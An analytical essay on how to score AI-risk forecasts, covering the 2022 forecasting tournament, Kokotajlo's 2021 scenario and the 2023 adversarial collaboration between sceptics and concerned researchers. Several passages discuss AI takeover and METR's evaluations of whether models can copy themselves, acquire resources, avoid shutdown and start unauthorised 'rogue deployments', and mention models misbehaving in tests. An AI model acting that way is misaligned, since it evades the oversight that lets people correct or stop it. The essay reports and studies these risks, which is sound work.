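Surveys record what experts believe, but finding out which experts tend to be right requires forecasts that can now be checked. Both sides cite past forecasts. Concerned people point out that AI keeps advancing faster than most people expected, while sceptics list those who promised human-level AI by dates that have passed. Both sides' evidence can be accurate and still mislead, because the people who compiled it chose their examples already knowing how each forecast had turned out.

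### How to score a record

An assessor can avoid much of this problem by working in a fixed order:

1. Collect every forecast the person or group made on the subject during a chosen period, including the ones nobody quotes.
2. Choose a scoring rule, and someone to judge unclear outcomes, before checking what happened.
3. Apply the same rule to a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue".
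4. Report the average over all the forecasts, and how many there were.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score:

> Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments use a version that is twice as large, so scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

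In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

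The Brier score rewards people for saying what they really think. If the true chance of an event is *q* and someone says *p*, her average score will be:

> q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only if she gives the true chance. If a campaigner correctly believes the chance is 10% but says 30% to raise alarm, she adds a penalty of 0.04 to her expected score. The penalty is the same for a sceptic who correctly believes 30% but says 10% to sound calm.

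A good forecaster can score terribly on a single event. Suppose she gives 40 unlikely events a 2.5% chance each, and one of them happens, as she should expect. She scores 0.95 on that event but only about 0.02 on average. A critic who quotes only that event can make her look foolish, so the assessor has to collect the other 39 forecasts too.

The date of an assessment can also distort a forecaster's record. A forecast that AI won't do something by 2030 fails as soon as AI does it, but a forecast that AI will do it by 2030 can't fail until the deadline. An assessor who checks in 2026 will therefore catch more mistakes by people who expected slow progress. To be fair to them, she should leave each question out of the average until its deadline passes, even if she already knows the answer.

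Scoring can barely distinguish between very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, another gives 0.0001%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is about 1.01, so an assessor would learn almost nothing about which of them had been right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They wrote forecasts, explained their reasoning and argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes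 combined, which appear below with the medians for AI alone:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The question about AI counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. A future in which AI permanently ruled a billion survivors would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction. Several teams argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. This is a good argument that some people would survive, but it gives little reason to think humans would keep control.

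Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute needed another way to score the long-range answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, had proposed judging people partly by how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In the tournament, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

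### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The table adds a Brier score for each group, treating every result as a yes-or-no event:

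| | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to get all four forecasts wrong.

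Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. That looks more like a general tendency to expect slow change than a wish to believe that AI is harmless.

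Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If each event in a set has a 5% chance, always answering 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.05, while always answering 5% gives 0.0475. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability therefore does only slightly better than one who always answers 0%, and a forecaster who always answers 15% does worse. The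 group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. They may have slightly outperformed the no-change algorithm, but not trend extrapolation.

Neither side can claim support from simple forecasting algorithms, such as predicting no change or extending past trends. Predicting no change would have meant giving zero probability to every unprecedented event in history. Extending trends has worked well for AI capabilities, but it can't be used to forecast human extinction because there is no past trend.

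The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy in the short run was correlated with how much they worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor concerned people can therefore settle the argument over the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% just by citing their general skill or their mistake about the Olympiad. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the test could have missed a modest link.

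Other contests complicate the comparison between experts and generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They greatly underestimated progress, and underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but AI experts underestimated it even more. So neither group has been reliably better at forecasting AI, and both have tended to underestimate progress.

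### Did the worried participants look for confirmation?

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It would be less puzzling, they say, if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was less risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. They report that, consistent with this explanation, strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would predict.

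This is some of the most direct evidence of bias among concerned people, and experienced researchers published it in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. But each finding has other possible explanations.

Some theories of AI risk predict this pattern without any bias. Someone who thinks AI will stay fairly harmless until it can outwit its makers has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. An experiment could separate this explanation from fear of embarrassment. Researchers would ask all participants for forecasts about 2030, telling half that their forecasts will be scored and published under their names and the other half that nobody will ever score them. The second group should give more extreme answers if fear of embarrassment restrains people, while the two groups should answer alike if their theory of AI explains the pattern.

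Small disagreements about yearly risk can also add up. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year and another thinks it is 0.01%. Their forecasts for the period from 2022 to 2030 differ by about 0.7 percentage points, but their forecasts for 2022 to 2100 differ by nearly 7. Comparing ratios as well as percentage points would show that their underlying disagreement hasn't changed, because the first forecast is about ten times the second in both periods.

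Ratios also help identify extreme forecasts among sceptics. If most people say 1%, a forecast of 10% is nine points away and a forecast of 0.1% is less than one point away. Yet both differ from the majority by a factor of ten, and neither can be scored before 2100. If unscored questions leave people free to believe what they like, that applies to sceptics too. The superforecasters didn't move towards the experts any more than the experts moved towards them.

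People might overestimate how worried others are because their own friends are worried. A researcher whose friends mostly fear superintelligence may honestly guess too high, and a sceptic with sceptical friends may guess too low. Researchers could ask participants how worried their closest colleagues are, then check whether that explains the errors in both camps.

The experts may also have been an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter's explanation was that superforecasters had more reason to see a long forecasting contest as a normal use of their time. The commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and that those most concerned about AI might also be more anxious. Temperament could matter most in forecasts of distant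 events, where there is little evidence to go on. Testing this would require personality questionnaires and a comparison group of busy academics who study something unrelated.

Several participants blamed the format for how few people changed their minds. They described slow exchanges of written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up study on the disagreement about AI.

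The lack of correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range worry doesn't settle the matter either. If the most worried participants were careless with all evidence, they should have scored worse on the first 38 questions. But Karger and colleagues think the prospect of feedback kept people honest about the near future, which would also produce no correlation. Their explanation is plausible, but an assessor should treat it as a hypothesis about both camps until somebody tests it by varying the scoring.

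### Daniel Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Concerned people often cite a much more impressive record. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him:

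| What he described | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Roughly right |
| By 2024, the US and China are fighting over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| By 2024, new factories begin to ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| In 2025, AI first matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy | An AI did well in 2022, though its opponents didn't know it was an AI |
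| In 2025, developers focus on letting models work for longer before answering | Right |
| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |
| In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right, but developers didn't get there by training them on games |

Kokotajlo also underestimated some things. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, but by his own later count the number was already in the billions.

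This is remarkable for someone writing in 2021, but it is hard to score, because a story gives no probabilities from which to calculate a Brier score. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (February 2025) extracted 35 predictions from the first three years and graded each as right, partly right or wrong. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, though the totals printed in the post are slightly different. Seven of the 9 predictions for 2022 were right, but only 5 of the 10 for 2023 and 7 of the 16 for 2024. His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, so the three-year average is a poor guide to his accuracy ten years ahead.

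Two graders can also read the same sentence differently. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 nobody would build anything substantially bigger than the models of 2023. One grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive successes, but Collier later counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The first grader also thought the prediction that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 was one of the worst, while a reader thought it was exactly right. Several graders should have scored the predictions separately, using rules written beforehand and without knowing whose predictions they were.

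The evaluation also lacks a good baseline. It gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 0.82 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. But Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, as the grader acknowledged. A better baseline would be other people's scenarios from 2021, graded in the same way. Kokotajlo himself invited this comparison when he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story that they had written at the time and that proved more accurate.

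There is also a selection effect, because few people would have written about the scenario in 2025 if it had failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", before listing several errors. Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with a sequel, so he had an interest in the original's reputation.

Suppose 100 people made bold predictions about AI in 2021, and two of them had real foresight. If people with foresight have a 50% chance of being right and everyone else has a 5% chance, about one success will come from foresight and about five from luck. Someone who hears only about the successes should give each of these forecasters only about a 17% chance of having foresight, up from 2% before the results were known.

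These numbers are invented, and they may be unfair to Kokotajlo. When he published his scenario, he knew of no other that was as detailed and more plausible, and a long series of correct details is less likely to be luck than one correct bold claim. But he told Collier that he got lucky with the exact years, and that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic had wrongly expected AGI by now. Their failed forecasts belong in the same collection. When Collier asked how far his record should move readers towards trusting him in general, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

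A similar mistake is to search for accurate forecasters who share one's own view. A commenter on the tournament's results noticed that three of the forecasters who stood out in a contest run by Alexander gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, who also had higher estimates, admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might explain why they noticed the pattern. An assessor who wanted to test the pattern would list every strong performer before looking up their views on AI.

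### Which parts of the claim a good record supports

Kokotajlo's published story ends before any catastrophe. In a later comment, he explained that AI takes over in 2027 in his unfinished draft, and that when he wrote the story he thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before 2029 as after it. He shared this because he thought many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. He based both the part that came true and the part he never published on the same trends, so the accuracy of the first gives some support to the second. But a takeover also requires dangerous goals, the ability to defeat humanity, and people failing to stop it, and trends in computing power and model size are weak evidence for any of those.

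The grader also found his predictions about society generally less accurate than his technical ones. His biggest mistake was about how governments, companies and political movements would use AI. This weakness matters because anyone forecasting a catastrophe has to predict how such institutions will behave under pressure.

On AI systems' goals, he predicted that researchers in 2025 would tempt models to misbehave in artificial tests, get confusing results, and argue about them. This largely happened. But he also expected that people could pick out evidence for almost any conclusion, so his success here doesn't favour either camp.

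The tournament offers a rough way to measure how much of the disagreement is about capabilities. Afterwards, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts said how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070:

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If their poor results on AI convinced the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, their own figures imply that their estimate of the risk of extinction would rise more than fourfold, to 1%. That would still be half the experts' estimate without any assumption about AGI. When both groups assume AGI, the experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than whether AGI arrives. The comparison is imprecise because the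 question that assumed AGI didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction. Forecasters who had misjudged the pace of AI so badly might also reconsider how much time people would have to respond, and the 1% may not reflect that.

The same limit applies to sceptics who forecast well. Someone who correctly predicted that AI propaganda would not transform politics by 2026 has shown some understanding of how slowly institutions change. Her forecasts of how fast companies and governments will adopt the next system deserve more trust, but her success is not evidence about what that system will try to do.

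## Having opponents investigate the question together

Two careful forecasters who know the same facts can expect very different things from superintelligence. Scoring their forecasts shows who has predicted better so far, but not why they disagree. They can look for the reason together in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design jointly to test their disagreement. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. The psychologists who compared how American liberals and conservatives respond to evidence worked this way. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but opponents in the AI debate can find out which earlier events would change their minds, and by how much.

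### How to run one

1. Recruit both sides by a written rule, such as "has given an estimate below 1%" and "has given an estimate above 10%", and find a moderator whom both accept.
2. Agree on the outcome, the deadline and what would count as AI having caused it.
3. Record everyone's probability and reasons before they talk to each other.
4. Have each person summarise an opponent's case until the opponent accepts the summary.
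5. Search together for cruxes that will have an answer within a few years. For each one, everyone records how likely it is, and what they would think of the main claim if it happened and if it didn't.
6. Record everyone's probability again, and ask those who moved what moved them.
7. Come back when the cruxes have answers, and compare people's new estimates with what they said they would think.

### The 2023 study

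The Forecasting Research Institute followed most of these steps in April and May 2023, after four months of argument in its 2022 tournament had changed few minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report what happened:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Basis for choosing them | Gave AI extinction by 2100 less than 1% in the tournament | Researchers expected them to say more than 10% |
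| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate, before and after | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% |
| Mean estimate, before and after | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Range afterwards | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with either fewer than a million people left or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. As in the tournament, permanent AI rule over surviving humans did not count, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe of this kind. But the definition explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

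Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which the two people summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The group came up with roughly 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of 4 others.

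The discussions account for less of the small change in the estimates than the table suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, which accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in the concerned group's mean. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the direction of their change depends on the choice of average.

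### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues set out to test four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the sides had never properly heard each other. Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for concern, and others suspected that the experts rarely spoke to thoughtful sceptics.

At the end of the 2023 study, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. Both groups said sceptics think that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. They said concerned people point to fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and companies' incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding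 doesn't explain the disagreement.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out even though it mirrors their own favourite argument. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one survey answer that put the point this way. A stricter test would mix sceptics' summaries of their own view with imitations and ask other sceptics to pick out the real ones. If they couldn't, the imitators would have shown that they understood the view.

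### How much a crux is worth

Perhaps the sides agreed about what would be dangerous but expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some event before then should bring their views closer. To look for such an event, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to measure how much a crux matters.

They illustrate the measure with an invented participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance. Her crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two results must average to her current 25%. On average, she expects to move up or down by about 7.5 percentage points.

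The researchers' measure, though, compares the crux with an oracle that simply tells her whether the catastrophe will happen. It uses the standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability *p*:

> H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. At 25%, the participant's uncertainty is 0.81. It would fall to 0.34 if the crux happened and rise to 0.88 if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.77. Learning whether the crux happened would remove about 0.04, or 5%, of her uncertainty, while the oracle would remove all of it.

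That 5% is typical of each concerned participant's best crux. For sceptics the figure was about 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to begin with. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% would contradict himself if he expected to learn much. He can give at most a 10% chance that his estimate will rise to 1%, because a higher chance would mean his present estimate should already be above 0.1%.

The most informative questions were different for the two groups. The figures below are separate medians, so they don't average out exactly:

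| Event by 2030 | Whose crux | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |
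| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to kill everyone will almost certainly exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not move at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people they trust to have good reasons than that they were showing tribal loyalty, as someone suspicious of both camps could claim. An experiment could test which explanation is right by showing participants the new evidence. If they trust their friends for their reasons, learning that those friends were persuaded should add very little once participants have read and understood the evidence.

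Several events that people constantly argue about turned out to be poor cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required testing before companies released AI systems. News of AI solving novel mathematical problems would barely change their estimates either. Sceptics would go to 0.12%, and the concerned would become slightly *less* worried. So it isn't surprising that AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis hasn't changed the dispute.

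People could disagree about what even an enormous economic change meant for AI risk. The researchers asked participants how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant said 43%, and the median sceptic said 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants thought the growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

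### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring opponents together was whether METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

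Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the numbers for a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

A discovery by METR would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would get closer only if METR found nothing. Their pooled forecasts give a discovery a 22% chance. At those odds, by the researchers' measure, the gap between them should shrink on average by about 5%, or a little over one percentage point.

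Even that depends on whose forecast about METR is right. Anyone who reasons consistently expects her own estimate to stay the same on average, so the expected gap does not shrink by Yael's figures, though it shrinks by nearly two points by Blake's. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that nothing will turn up.

Some concerned participants, however, said a discovery would reassure them, because it would mean testers could catch dangerous abilities in time. Counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version, the question was still the best available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

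METR has since developed the kind of assessment that could answer it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 as a big step forward in judging the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. The models of early 2026 therefore lacked the third ability, though METR expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months.

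METR's researchers have also published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it is weaker evidence on this question than METR's own examination of the models. In September, METR's president testified about actual incidents at a Senate hearing on AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). An incident can be evidence about one of the three abilities, but answering the question requires a conclusion about all of them.

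METR's findings from early 2026 therefore did not meet the condition, but the question has more than four years left. The median sceptic's 1% chance that it will be met already looks too low, since agents have gone part of the way there. Even if METR reaches that conclusion, the median sceptic has said they would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 1%.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

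The sides came much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
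| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

These are also separate medians, which is why the sceptics' figures add up to more than 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants.

They disagreed about what happens afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time, as with self-driving cars, and thought AI would need robots before it could gain much power over the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

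The sceptics' 30% forecast is evidence against the crude accusation that they can't bear to think badly of AI. It is less clear whether it shows real agreement between the two groups. A worldwide fall in well-being could be temporary, and someone who expects one need not expect extinction. Harm in the year 2700 also wouldn't threaten the job, reputation or children of anyone alive today, so someone who wanted to feel safe could comfortably predict it. Nobody can check either group's forecasts for the next thousand years.

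The dates matter a great deal for policy, because if most of the danger lies after 2100, people have generations to study it. But several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One called a 1% risk high, and another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### Different ideas of what is normal

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining disagreement was about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked to the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that this species will live safely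 beside something more intelligent.

The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A reader on the forum wondered whether concerned people trust long arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. Trusting them only about AI could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

Another reader offered a more charitable explanation. Nothing like superintelligence has existed before, so a sceptic only has to point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain why, which takes several steps. This seems right, but as a third reader replied, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and a position deserves no extra credit for being hard to argue for.

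That third reader also thought the AI safety side had more reason to be biased, because people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That difference in stakes is plausible, but the sceptics also had reasons not to move. Superforecasters are known for keeping calm when others get carried away, and those in the study had already committed to low numbers in the tournament. The institute could check part of this by giving both groups an unfamiliar question unrelated to AI, with a long argument on one side and a long record on the other. If the groups split as they do over AI, they differ in how they reason generally.

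### Auditing the study

Open Philanthropy paid for the study. It has long funded work on AI safety, so it had a reason to want the concerned side to do well. Its staff also suggested concerned participants, recommended reading for the sceptics and joined an expert question session. But the sceptics hardly changed their views, which is not what a funder hoping to spread concern would have wanted, so the funding is a poor explanation for the main result.

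Its influence on who took part is more worrying. Staff and their contacts chose many of the concerned participants, and probably knew best the people who thought as they did. Eleven other people, perhaps university researchers with no link to the effective altruism movement, might have named different cruxes. The researchers also left out anyone between the two camps. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore partly reflects recruitment, and is a poor measure of how much AI experts in general disagree.

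With eleven people on each side, each group's median is its sixth-highest answer. One person moving from 25% to 20% could account for the whole change in the concerned group's median, and at least one participant made that move. Many of the cruxes are also too close in value to rank reliably. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, but it is still based on only 22 participants.

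Either side could use the unequal hours against the other. A concerned reader might say that the sceptics had more than twice as much time and still missed the point, and a sceptic might say that the concerned didn't take the exercise seriously. The sceptics had extra reading and sessions with experts on AI risk, while the concerned had no equivalent training in the sceptics' case. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned would. A repeat should give each side a reading list chosen by the other and pay both for the same number of hours.

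### What the failure to agree can show

People who argue for eight weeks and barely change their minds are not necessarily biased. In odds, the two groups' medians began at 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, a factor of 333 apart. Moving the typical sceptic up to 25% would have taken more than eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 and all pointing the same way, but the participants mostly exchanged arguments that had been public for years.

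Scientists who can run experiments don't always come to agree either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars in such projects described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in this last group had learned when each side's theory held, without giving up their own theory.

Three explanations remain for the AI study, and they could all be true: the participants were biased, they started from different priors, or nobody had decisive evidence. The search for cruxes most directly supports the lack of evidence, since 22 motivated people and a research team couldn't find a question that would close more than a small part of the typical gap by 2030. But wishful thinking can also shape a person's priors, and no amount of discussion will reveal it.

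The recorded forecasts offer a better test than the discussions did. The concerned participant with the 20% crux said in 2023 that she would drop to 6.2% if it happened. If it happens in 2029 and she reports 22%, but can point to nothing else that has changed, she has broken a rule she set when she didn't know which answer would suit her. A sceptic who promised to go to 1% and stays at 0.1% has done the same. Researchers could compare how often each side breaks such promises, though 22 people are too few to prove that the camps are equally biased.

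### Agreeing on the next few years

Another group of opponents skipped the forecasting questions and wrote down what they already agreed on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. That July, people from both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini, who was also there, later drafted a joint statement, and the two teams edited it until everyone accepted it.

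The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, came out in November 2025 with eleven points. Much of it turns on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, including learning and working independently. The teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI, if anyone built and deployed it within ten years, would not be normal at all. They also agree that:

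- nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned;
- AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres;
- companies should be open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Some of this agreement is less substantial than it looks. Defining strong AGI as matching top humans at nearly everything almost guarantees that its arrival wouldn't be normal. Other points are only that something is "possible", which people can accept even if they disagree widely about how likely it is. The policy points are more significant, because in them both teams commit to particular measures that some AI companies might dislike.

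Agreement between opponents also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after they published this prediction, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction hasn't failed, because a mathematician was involved, but it looks much less safe than when five people from rival camps endorsed it.

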